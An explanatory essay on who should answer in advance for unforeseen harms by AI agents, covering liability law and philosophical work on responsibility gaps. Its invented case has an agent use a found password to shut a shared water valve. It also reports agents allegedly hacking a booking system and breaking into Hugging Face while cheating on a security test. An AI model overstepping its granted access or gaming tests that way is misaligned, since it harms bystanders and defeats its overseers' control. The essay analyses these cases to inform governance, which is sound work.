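# Assigning responsibility in advance for what autonomous AI systems do in unforeseen situations

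## What has to be assigned, to whom, and why before deployment

Assigning responsibility in advance means settling, before an AI system goes into use, which people or organisations will answer for what it does, including things nobody expected. This has become pressing with AI agents, which plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. Conventional software follows steps that a programmer wrote down. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's user sets only the goal, while the agent works out the means and may change them along the way. The more autonomous an agent is, meaning the less humans intervene between instruction and outcome, the more often it will do something that no person has looked at beforehand.

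Suppose a property manager asks an AI agent to stop a leak in a flat over a holiday weekend. The agent can read the firm's email, use a web browser and book contractors for up to £500. No plumber is free, but the agent finds a four-year-old email containing the password to a remote-controlled valve in the basement. It logs in and shuts the valve. This stops the leak but also cuts off the water next door, where a man is halfway through home dialysis. He spends the night in hospital, and the bakery below him loses its Saturday trade. The company that trained the underlying model had tested it against thousands of dangerous requests. The software firm that turned the model into a repairs assistant had tested for double bookings and overspending, and the property manager had set the spending cap. None of them had considered that the agent might shut off a water valve.

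The patient and the baker will want to know who owes them something, and each of the three companies can honestly point to the other two. Who should have been named as responsible before the agent ran?

Real cases resemble this invented one. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) recounts a larger case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents surprised their makers by getting onto the internet and breaking into the software platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test.

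### The parties and what each can see

Several organisations usually stand between a model and the person it harms, and together they form its supply chain. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer turns the model into a service or puts it to work for a particular purpose, often with tools that other firms supply. The user gives the system its task. A third party feels the effect without having had any part in producing it. (The EU's AI Act uses other names: its "provider" is the developer, and its "deployer" is the party Reed and colleagues call the user.)

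Real chains can be longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven steps, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system. Each step may be carried out by a different firm, possibly in a different country, or one company may fill several roles. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up with a working group of lawyers, sets out what each kind of party controls. The table combines its list with Reed and colleagues' account of who knows what.

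| Party | Controls | Usually cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and method, safety testing, built-in safeguards, stated uses | How others adapt the model and what users ask of it |
| Tool provider | How the tool works, who may call it, its security | When an agent will call the tool, and for what |
| Deployer | The agent's tools and data access, its standing instructions, points where a person must approve | The model's basic behaviour; how heavily users will rely on the result |
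| User | The goal, the context, whether anyone watches | Design flaws, and weaknesses that firms further up the chain know about |
| Third party | Almost nothing | The whole chain |

The company that controls a risk may therefore not be the one that knows about it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may never learn of a risk it is supposed to manage. A supplier may keep the risk quiet for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also exist only when the parts are combined, as happened with the valve. That hazard required a model ready to use a password it came across, a product that gave the model access to a whole mailbox, and a mailbox with an old password in it. No company created the hazard alone, and none could have found it by inspecting only its own part.

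Reed and colleagues conclude that assigning all responsibility to one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is a strong point about fairness between companies, but it does much less for an injured person, who knows less than any of the companies and cannot work out each one's share of the liability.

### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask who is responsible for the valve may be asking any of five things, and the answers differ.

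Causing the harm is a matter of fact. The dialysis stopped because the agent shut the valve, and the agent would not have shut it if any of the three companies had acted differently. All three therefore contributed to the harm, so causation does little to settle who is responsible. A person is to blame only if they also knew or should have known of the danger, could have acted, and did not. The property manager who left a password in an inbox may deserve some blame, though hardly in proportion to the resulting night in hospital.

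Answerability means owing others an explanation and a response, whether or not one is to blame. Farrar's account of MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses, illustrates the difference. The chatbot told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire staff for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give those answers, so it is hard to find a culprit, but it is much easier to see that the city owed the public a correction.

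A duty to prevent harm attaches to a role before anything has gone wrong, and a company can divide it internally. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from the European Commission's technology directorate, analyses one such scheme. Under the EU's code for general-purpose AI, developers divide four jobs among their people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give these people the staff, money, information and computing power they need to do those jobs.

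Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or bear a penalty for it. A company can be liable for a harm, to blame for it, or both.

Before deployment, the parties or a legislature can assign the duties to prevent harm, to answer for it and to pay for it, and these need not all go to the same party. The software firm might have to keep its agent away from stored passwords and take the patient's call, while the developer funds part of the compensation. But nobody can decide in advance who will have caused an accident, and no agreement can make a blameless person guilty. A prior question is whether it is fair to make anyone answer when nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

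### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Showing that nobody could have foreseen an event is far harder than showing that nobody did, because it requires showing that a reasonable person in the same position would not have anticipated it. The three companies plainly had not foreseen the closed valve, but a tester who asked what an agent might do with a mailbox full of credentials would probably have thought of something close to it.

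The Law Commission gives a harder example. A household robot has passed a huge number of tests without hurting anyone, and its makers designed it expressly to recognise and avoid people. In one home it injures an infant while cleaning, and no one can discover why. The makers can argue that the injury was not reasonably foreseeable, but the English law of negligence counts even very small risks as foreseeable and does not require anyone to have predicted the exact mechanism. The relevant risk is that a machine sharing a floor with a baby might hurt the baby, for whatever reason. The makers may still escape liability if they took every reasonable precaution. A harm can therefore be legally foreseeable even though nobody foresaw it, and still be nobody's legal fault. The result often depends on how broadly the harm is described, and that depends on the legal tests of foreseeability.

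The two kinds of surprise call for different assignments. When a harm was foreseeable but no one foresaw it, someone could have looked harder, so it helps to have given someone that job in advance. When no reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, no one could have been told to take a specific precaution against it, so the assignment can only settle who answers for the harm and who bears the loss.

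### The legal routes

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued or prosecuted, so liability has to fall on a human being or an organisation. In a 2024 case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

Companies in a supply chain mostly divide liability between themselves by contract. IMDA gives the example of a firm whose agent buys goods all week but whose staff check the purchases only once a week; the firm can negotiate a right to cancel within seven days. But under the rule lawyers call privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it. The patient and the baker cannot claim on what the three companies promised one another, because they signed none of the contracts.

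Strangers usually have to rely on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must establish four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the standard that duty required.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the loss.
- **Remoteness:** the loss is not too remote, which in practice means that harm of that type was reasonably foreseeable.

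To hold the software firm liable, the patient would have to show that the firm owed a duty of care to a neighbour of its customer's building and that it was careless to give the agent unrestricted access to a mailbox. He would also have to show that proper care would have kept the water on and that this type of injury was a foreseeable result, and most of the evidence is on the firm's servers.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. Courts and legislatures have mostly reserved it for dangerous activities and defective products. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that American product liability law makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product with defective design, manufacture or accompanying information. The claimant still has to prove the defect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*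 (2026) explains that EU Directive 2024/2853 now counts software and AI as products and covers defects that arise as a system learns after release. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade site ActuIA, points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, so on the street with the valve, the patient might have a claim but the baker would not.

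Lawyers disagree about how much these routes leave uncovered. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, concluded in July 2026 that English law can generally cope without a new regime for AI. It said a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Its statement does not bind any court. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more pessimistic about US law. He sees a risk that an agent will do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main American hacking statute, for example, requires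 proof of intent.

The two views are closer than they sound. The taskforce was writing about private claims for unintended harm. Even there, it accepts that if nobody is at fault and Britain's narrow product liability rules don't apply, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). In the valve case, a man who needed dialysis would bear the harm.

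### What early assignment buys, and what it costs

Liability has to be assigned before deployment because by the time a court settles it, it is too late to take precautions. A software firm that knows it will pay for whatever its agent does with a customer's mailbox has a reason to look for passwords before release. But the threat of having to pay is not enough by itself. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that punishing the deployer afterwards "does not explain what kept the autonomous component from choosing the shortcut". Someone also has to build controls into the system, and that person needs to know in advance that this is their job.

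Assigning responsibility before deployment also helps projects get insurance, because insurers can price a risk much more easily once they know who bears it. The Law Commission observes that legal uncertainty can prevent a project from getting cover, which may stop the project altogether; if the project goes ahead uninsured and harms someone, the victim may be left without help or dependent on public money.

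Victims also need to know whom to approach. Product liability already provides for this to some extent. Where suing the producer is impractical, the injured person may be able to claim against the importer or, in some cases, the supplier. IMDA's working group discussed a similar arrangement for agents, in which one named company compensates the victim first and then recovers contributions from the others. The patient would deal only with that company, and the companies would settle among themselves how far the model, the mailbox and the password each contributed to the harm.

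The drawback of assigning responsibility in advance is that the rule is fixed before anyone knows the facts. A judge looking back at the valve case can ask who knew what and adjust each party's share of liability, but an advance rule that makes the deployer fully liable will apply even if it later turns out that the developer had seen its model misuse passwords and kept quiet. Early rules also reflect who had the power to write them. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by a customer's AI agent with the customer, and IMDA's group worried that every firm in a chain would disclaim what it could, leaving consumers with the risk. The group also thought that control of the most advanced agents may shift towards developers, in which case today's allocations would place responsibility on the wrong party.

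Much of this cost can be avoided if the early rule settles only what must be settled early: who takes which precautions, who speaks to the victim and who pays first. The final shares of responsibility can be decided later from the evidence, provided someone has kept it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that people must make and document their decisions about foreseeability, authority and obligation before deployment.

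### The order of the work

The moral question of whether anyone can fairly answer for what nobody foresaw comes first, because if no one can, naming a party only produces a scapegoat. Someone then has to map where the particular system will act without a person checking, since surprises there take effect before anyone can catch them, and estimate how many situations testing has missed. Those findings inform the legal judgement about which unforeseen harms still count as foreseeable. Until that judgement is made, there is nothing definite to divide among developers, deployers and users, and no basis for choosing between liability for fault and liability without it. Limits on what the system may do alone come next, because a party that has accepted a risk will want a say in how large it is. In the valve case, forbidding the system to use credentials that the user had not expressly supplied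 would have kept the water running. Regulators of self-driving vehicles and of financial firms have already worked through much of this sequence, so a new assignment can be compared with their rules.

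## Deciding whether anyone can fairly answer for what nobody foresaw

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist. For someone assigning responsibility in advance, the kind of responsibility that is missing matters just as much. A person who cannot fairly be blamed for what a machine unexpectedly did may still owe the victim an explanation or money.

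### The argument from lost control

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), builds the case in steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control and answers for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
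3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict or control what it will do in a given case.
4. Human supervision cannot always restore control, because some machines work too fast for anyone to follow or have information that the person watching lacks.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of what these machines do.
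6. Society must either give them up, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

Two Mars rovers illustrate the third step. A technician on Earth steers the first through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. The second rover steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each kind of ground was to cross, and uses those records to choose a route. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can truthfully say that the software worked as designed and that the rover acted on experience it had gained on Mars.

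The agent that shut the water valve resembles the second rover, even if its underlying model learned nothing after release. It acted on an old email that neither the developer nor the software firm had seen.

The argument is weakest between the third step and the fifth. A maker who cannot predict a particular error may still know roughly how often errors will happen. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote because a statistic about lifts does not guarantee against errors. That is true, but a maker can decide whether a product is safe enough to sell without a guarantee. Drug companies do this without knowing which patient will have a rare reaction. Matthias partly concedes the point in discussing a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer is not responsible for that particular delay, but might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.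 People who can no longer control what a machine does can therefore still control whether to release it, and much of the later debate is about how far that decision makes them responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. This makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because societies already spread the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance, as Matthias notes. Matthias later stressed corporate power, saying in The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

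The philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines a weapon that attacks soldiers who are clearly surrendering. Its designers did not choose the attack, and punishing the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer. The remaining candidate is the officer who sent it, but Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes answer for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, 2017). He holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

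This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to AI agents. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that Sparrow has in mind machines that can choose their own ends yet feel nothing. The property manager had told the repairs agent to stop a leak, so the agent chose only the means. Sparrow's prohibition also depends on a special rule about killing in war, whereas in civilian life people put up with many accidents for which nobody is responsible.

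### The taxi that answers for itself

One way to fill the gap is to hold the machine itself responsible. In Danks and Kirby's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (2024), written for The Conversation, an empty self-driving taxi parks itself to reduce congestion, then hits a pedestrian on a crossing after someone hails it. Danks and Kirby look for an answer in the work of medieval theologians, who had asked how people designed by an all-knowing God could be responsible for their actions. The theologians distinguished the intellect, which people use to work out what it would be rational to do, from the will, which they use to choose among the remaining possibilities. On a rainy day, you use your intellect to decide to take an umbrella and your will to choose the red one. In their view, if your intellect leaves only one possible action, you are not morally responsible for taking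 it.

On this analogy, developers supply the taxi's "intellect" when they choose how it learns and how it can respond. If they wrote an explicit rule for crossings, they answer for what the taxi does at one. But if the crossing has unusual markings, or the taxi has learned something its developers did not intend, the action comes mainly from the taxi's "will", and the taxi is responsible. By the same reasoning, the repairs agent would answer for the closed valve, because nobody had written a rule about valves.

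*The AI responsibility dilemma*, a reply in the newsletter The Grey Matter, objects that nobody can penalize a taxi. It cites a case from the Greek city of Thasos, where a man flogged the statue of a dead athlete every night until it fell and killed him. The citizens convicted the statue of murder and threw it into the sea. The essay argues that punishing a taxi would be just as absurd, because a taxi has no experiences and so no reason to prefer one outcome to another. A company has no feelings either, but its people do, and they can feel a penalty on the company.

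The philosophers Altehenger and Menges disagree that blame needs a target that can suffer. They argue that blaming AI systems could serve many of the functions that blaming people serves. Even if they are right, blaming the taxi does little for the pedestrian, because the taxi still cannot pay a hospital bill. Danks and Kirby also weaken their own proposal by describing such systems as essentially deterministic and almost certainly unable to shape their own values, which most philosophers think a moral agent must be able to do. The taxi's "will" then seems to be little more than a name for the point where the developers' explicit instructions ended.

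The essay's other objection is that firms would have an incentive to specify less, even where detailed rules would be safer, because this would reduce their responsibility. Suppose one firm writes careful rules for crossings, including those with faded paint, while a competitor trains its taxi on driving data and writes no rules. The careful firm would be responsible for its taxi's accidents, but responsibility for accidents involving the competitor's taxi would fall on the taxi itself.

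This objection assumes that the company is excused if the taxi is responsible, which Danks and Kirby do not claim. They ask whether the company would be liable and admit that they disagree with each other about the full answer. But if the company must still explain the accident and pay for it, calling the taxi responsible adds nothing to the assignment of responsibility. If it doesn't have to, the incentive is as bad as the essay warns. AIhub raises a similar concern about vocabulary, that calling a system's functional independence "moral agency" gives people a way to deflect responsibility.

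Danks has since put more weight on companies. In the University of Virginia's *Q&A* (2026), he says that organisations creating AI systems should bear some accountability when the systems fail, though he also raises the possibility of some form of legal personhood for AI. He also warns against assigning accountability unfairly. If a hospital requires a radiologist to sign off every AI diagnosis without allowing time to check it, someone is accountable for each error, but only because the hospital has made the radiologist a scapegoat.

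### Agreeing beforehand to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's claims that the programmer of a truly autonomous weapon is not to blame and that punishing the weapon is meaningless. They propose that a president or general who wants to deploy such weapons must first agree publicly to take the blame, and the punishment, for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The leader need not have caused the particular act, because the agreement itself connects the leader to it.

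They compare this with a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers as part of the job. Someone who consents to take part in medical research likewise takes on some responsibility. Consent is supposed to distinguish the arrangement from scapegoating, so the commander must know what the weapons can do and be free to refuse. If someone forces the commander to sign, that person is arguably responsible. The commander also gets the praise when the weapons behave well.

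The proposal is attractive in practice because a commander who expects punishment has a strong reason to check the weapons first. If nobody is willing to sign for them, they should not be deployed.

Champagne and Tonkens want the commander's signature to make blame fitting, but Kiener (2022) argues in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* that it cannot. To blame someone is to find a fault in them or their conduct. If the commander took every proper precaution, there is no fault, so blame does not fit, even if the commander promised to accept it. Kiener compares this to people declaring themselves worthy of hatred, which does not make it fitting to hate them. If the commander was careless, blame fits without any signature. Punishment raises the same difficulty, because a criminal conviction condemns the offender as well as imposing a burden.

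Champagne and Tonkens might point out that some criminal offences carry strict liability too. Kiener answers that these are mostly minor regulatory offences with little stigma, whereas the commander could face conviction for a massacre. Such offences also normally make those who benefit most from a dangerous activity liable for its harms, but a commander fights for a country. It would be fairer to let the commander decide each time whether to accept liability, but if the commander declined, the responsibility gap would remain.

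Kiener's objection that the commander did nothing wrong succeeds against blaming the commander. Champagne and Tonkens respond to the charge that the commander did not cause the harm, but that response does not answer Kiener. Some of their proposal still stands. A commander would have much the same reason to be careful if, under the agreement, they could lose their office or have to pay a large sum, and a person can agree to accept those losses without anyone pretending that they are guilty.

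### Agreeing to owe an answer

Kiener thinks people can become answerable by consenting to it. In his account, an answerable person owes an explanation and may also have to apologize, follow up on the victim's wellbeing and take steps to prevent a repetition. Someone involved with an AI system can take on these duties just by declaring that they do, before or after any harm.

Kiener's argument starts from promises. A promise gives the person who receives it some control over what the other person is obliged to do, since they can insist on it or waive it. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind because people have an interest in that kind of control. Kiener argues that people harmed by an AI system have a similar interest in being owed an explanation. Being owed one is worth more than happening to receive one, because it shows that their injury is more than property damage in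 an insurance claim and gives them a say in what happens next. Kiener reasons that if an interest in control can explain why promises bind, the victim's interest can explain why taking answerability binds.

Only people involved in developing or using the system can do this, because a stranger who stepped forward would have nothing meaningful to say and might insult the victim. Kiener suggests looking at how close a person was to the harm and how much their contribution mattered. In the valve case, the property manager was closest to the accident, but the software firm's contribution mattered more because it gave the agent a whole mailbox to search.

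One worry is that nobody will volunteer. Kiener admits that volunteering may only narrow the gap, so he would allow answerability to be a condition of holding certain positions. He calls this strict answerability and develops the idea at length in a 2025 book. Strict answerability is easier to justify than strict criminal liability because asking people for an explanation does not condemn them.

Another objection is that the declaration is redundant, because anyone who can give victims an explanation they badly need may already have a duty to do so. Kiener replies that wanting someone to have an obligation does not create one. However much a neighbour wishes you were obliged to paint his house, you are not. Where a duty to help already exists, the declaration can still make it more specific and make clear to the victim whom to approach.

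Explaining what happened and preventing a repetition make sense whether or not anyone was at fault, but the apology is harder to account for. Kiener holds that a genuine apology requires responsibility, which the declaration is meant to supply. But an apology from someone who did nothing wrong is still odd, and a victim may hear only regret.

Kiener leaves payment aside, but his objections to strict liability are mainly about condemnation and stigma. A promise to cover someone's losses, like those insurers sell, involves neither. So consent can create duties to respond and to pay, but it cannot create blame.

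### Answering for a task one has handed over

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, does not rely on a declaration. One of her cases is a care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe, and each robot adapts to its user. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists, though arguably nobody was negligent.

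Porter accepts that nobody had the relevant knowledge or control when the robot pulled. She argues that the people who delegated the task are still responsible, as though they had acted personally, because they started the task and authorised the machine to carry it out in their place. Starting something isn't enough to make a person responsible for what follows. A person who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder, because the ball was not acting in the organiser's place.

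The decision to delegate is made at three levels. A user hands over the task, regulators approve the system or set the acceptable risk, and developers constrain how it behaves. Porter holds people at all three responsible, so a regulator assigning responsibility may have to include itself. It may also be unclear whom an AI system is acting for, which Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the "moral proxy problem". Porter answers that it acts for both the user and the developers, because it takes the user's place in the world and its way of deciding represents the developers.

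Porter uses "responsible" to mean that others may fairly judge these people for what happened. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they weighed only the likelihood and severity of harm and ignored moral values such as fairness, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk to others. This account avoids Kiener's objection because any blame is for a fault in the decision to delegate. In the valve case, blame would depend partly on whether booking plumbers was a good enough reason to let an agent read every email the firm had ever received.

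However, delegation has limits. The property manager authorised a repair, which arguably didn't include using an old password to shut off a neighbour's water. An employer can sometimes say that an employee went beyond their instructions. That excuse is weaker for someone who bought an agent because it would choose its own methods, but it still has some force, especially if the supplier never explained how far the agent might go.

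### Doubts about the gap

The gap these proposals are meant to fill may rarely arise. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a gap as a situation in which an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but she is plainly to blame.

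A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to name conduct that would be blameless with an autonomous system but blameworthy with a conventional machine. He thinks nobody has yet done so.

The valve example suggests a possible answer. Conventional software would have shut off the water only if someone had written an instruction to do it, and one could ask that person why they did not check who else used the supply. With the agent, nobody decided to shut off the water. People made only the earlier decisions about testing and access, which may all have been reasonable. If so, there would be a gap in responsibility, though a much narrower one than Matthias described.

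Königs also questions why anyone should worry about the gaps that do exist. He argues that they will not make people careless, since carelessness remains blameworthy, and he doubts that it is always unjust to make blameless people pay for damage. He argues against Sparrow that an army can show respect for its enemies in other ways, above all by avoiding civilian deaths, and that avoiding those deaths might even require autonomous weapons.

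Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. This settles little, because Königs could call the same situation an absence of blame and ask again what is wrong with it. Champagne argues more persuasively that pressure on companies has to come before release, since afterwards they can say nothing connects them to what the machine did. But he limits the gap to machines with something like free will, whose makers contributed nothing to their decisions, and says nobody has built one yet. The repairs agent is not such a machine, because its developer trained it and the software firm chose its tools.

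Other sceptics focus on the people in charge. In a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, Himmelreich bases a commander's responsibility on control, at least where the commander could have chosen a safer course by not deploying the weapon. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap in military AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. These arguments are stronger when an organisation ignored a risk than when it looked hard for risks and missed one.

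Kiener assumed in 2022, for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps exist, but now argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with too many responsible people rather than too few. This fits the valve case well, since all three companies contributed to the accident. Königs treats the involvement of many contributors as a separate difficulty, the "problem of many hands", which also occurs with ordinary technology.

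If too many people are responsible, rather than none, naming one in advance concentrates responsibility instead of filling a gap. Kiener had already suggested in his 2022 article that a declaration could transfer responsibility from a group whose members each have an unclear share to one person, who becomes its main holder. The patient needs that person in either case.

### What a regulator can assign

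The positions leave a regulator with different options.

| Position | Whom others may blame | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, for what a learning machine does beyond anyone's control | Prohibit the machine, or spread the losses through tax or insurance; require warnings to buyers |
| Sparrow | Nobody, for the choices of a fully autonomous weapon | Prohibit the weapon |
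| Danks and Kirby | The developer for programmed behaviour, the machine for the rest | Assign the first part to the developer; the theory leaves the second part open |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Whoever agreed to it beforehand | Forbid deployment until someone suitable signs |
| Kiener on taking answerability | Only people at fault | Make a duty to explain and follow up a condition of certain roles |
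| Porter | Those who delegated carelessly or without good enough reason | Require users, developers and approving bodies to justify the decision to delegate |
| Königs | Anyone careless or malicious | Penalise carelessness, and perhaps make blameless parties pay |
| Kiener on abundance | Possibly many people | Choose one of them as the main contact |

A duty to respond is the safest thing to assign, because it does not depend on who is right about the responsibility gap. Kiener's case for the duty assumes that gaps exist, but nothing in Königs's argument counts against the duty itself. In the valve case, a regulator could require the software firm to name someone to hold this duty before it sells the repairs assistant. That person would need access to the agent's records and the authority to change or stop the product. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as the radiologist who signs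 without time to look. They would also need to know what the agent can reach, because they can hardly consent to answer for something they don't know about.

Punishment requires evidence of fault, though the fault may lie in the decision to release the agent rather than in anything that happened during the incident. Whether a blameless company should pay compensation is a more open question. None of these arguments shows that it must always pay, but a regulator can make payment a condition of selling the agent without calling the company guilty.

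## Mapping where the system will act without a person checking

Anyone who agrees to answer for an AI agent needs to know when it will act alone. Knowing its task is not enough. The property manager in the valve case knew that the task was to stop a leak, but couldn't tell from this that the agent would touch a valve in the basement. A useful map lists the actions the agent could take to reach its goal, who would see each one before it took effect, and when that person would be away.

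### The goal and the means

Reed and colleagues call the user's choice of goal "goal autonomy" and the agent's choice of means "solution autonomy". An agent with solution autonomy may call on other AI systems, use outside services and make payments. When an AI system only recommends, a person still decides whether to act, even if that person has stopped reading the recommendations carefully. An agent's odd choice of means, by contrast, takes effect without anyone deciding whether to act on it.

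Employers also let staff choose their own methods, but Reed and colleagues think agents are harder to predict than new employees, because agents may confuse correlation with cause and accept risks that the user would refuse. A human caretaker sent to stop the leak would probably have considered who else used the water.

Data on coding agents give some idea of how many decisions people leave to the system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to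 around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

These figures slightly weaken Reed and colleagues' distinction, because the agent also made nearly a third of the planning decisions. Users whom the classifier rated as experts set off about 12 actions per instruction, compared with about five for novices, which is evidence against the idea that skilled users watch each step more closely. The study excluded sessions without a user taking part, in which the agent presumably decides more.

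A designer who lists only goals will therefore miss most of what the agent chooses. When a person checks also matters. In defining autonomy, IMDA's working group asks whether people approve the intermediate steps or only the result. A manager who checked only the result of the valve job would have seen only that the leak had stopped.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by what the user still has to do. They imagine an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and change only the user's role from one example to the next. In each example, the user asks the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

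1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and offers to complete lines of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over any part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, asking the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but cannot take the controls.
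4. **Approver.** The agent chooses its own sources and datasets. It stops only when it is stuck, needs a login the user has not shared, or reaches an action that the user marked beforehand as needing approval.
5. **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. This matters for assigning responsibility because whoever made the decision can be asked to defend it.

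However, one label rarely fits a whole product. The property manager was an approver for spending above £500 and an observer for everything else, so the agent could shut a valve without approval because doing so costs nothing. The rule about logins would not have helped either, because an agent that stops when it lacks a password can carry on once it finds one in the mailbox. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are important enough to need approval, and that inattentive users may approve whatever they are shown.

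The person the design relies on may also not know they have a role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a user study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent. A designer who writes "user approves" on the map should find out whether users know they are expected to approve.

### Separating autonomy from reach

How much an agent does unsupervised is separate from how much it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator, which may run all day without anyone watching and do little harm. Another agent may have many powerful tools but ask before using each one.

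*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) divides this second dimension, here called reach, into five steps. At the lowest step, an agent works only on text that someone gives it. At the next three, it can also use safe local tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At the highest step, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. How easily an action can be undone depends on the action itself, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover.

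Combining autonomy and reach gives a small grid, filled in here for the repairs agent.

| What the agent does | A person approves first | Nobody approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only | Opens a tenant's file at the manager's request | Searches the mailbox overnight for a plumber's number |
| Makes changes that are cheap to undo | Drafts a booking for the manager to confirm | Reserves a slot that the firm can cancel free of charge |
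| Makes changes that are costly to undo | Pays a non-refundable call-out fee once the manager agrees | Shuts off water that other homes use |

Safin and Balta argue that an agent's reach should shrink as its autonomy grows, because fewer people are there to catch its mistakes. They consider an agent that only reads and reports a good candidate for running alone, and an agent that files contracts by itself the hardest to justify. Their diagram of this trade-off is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, so designers can use it to rank two designs but not to determine how much reach is too much.

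The valve case shows that undoing an action may not undo its effects, which makes the grid harder to fill in. An engineer might have put closing the valve in the middle row because anyone with the password could have reopened it in seconds, but reopening it would not have given the patient back his interrupted treatment. The designer has to ask what the action would do to people before anyone noticed.

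An agent can also extend its reach by reading. Safin and Balta count the information an agent can see as part of its reach, along with its tools. The repairs agent moved from the top row to the bottom when it found the old password, though no one had given it a new tool.

### Stating the conditions it was designed for

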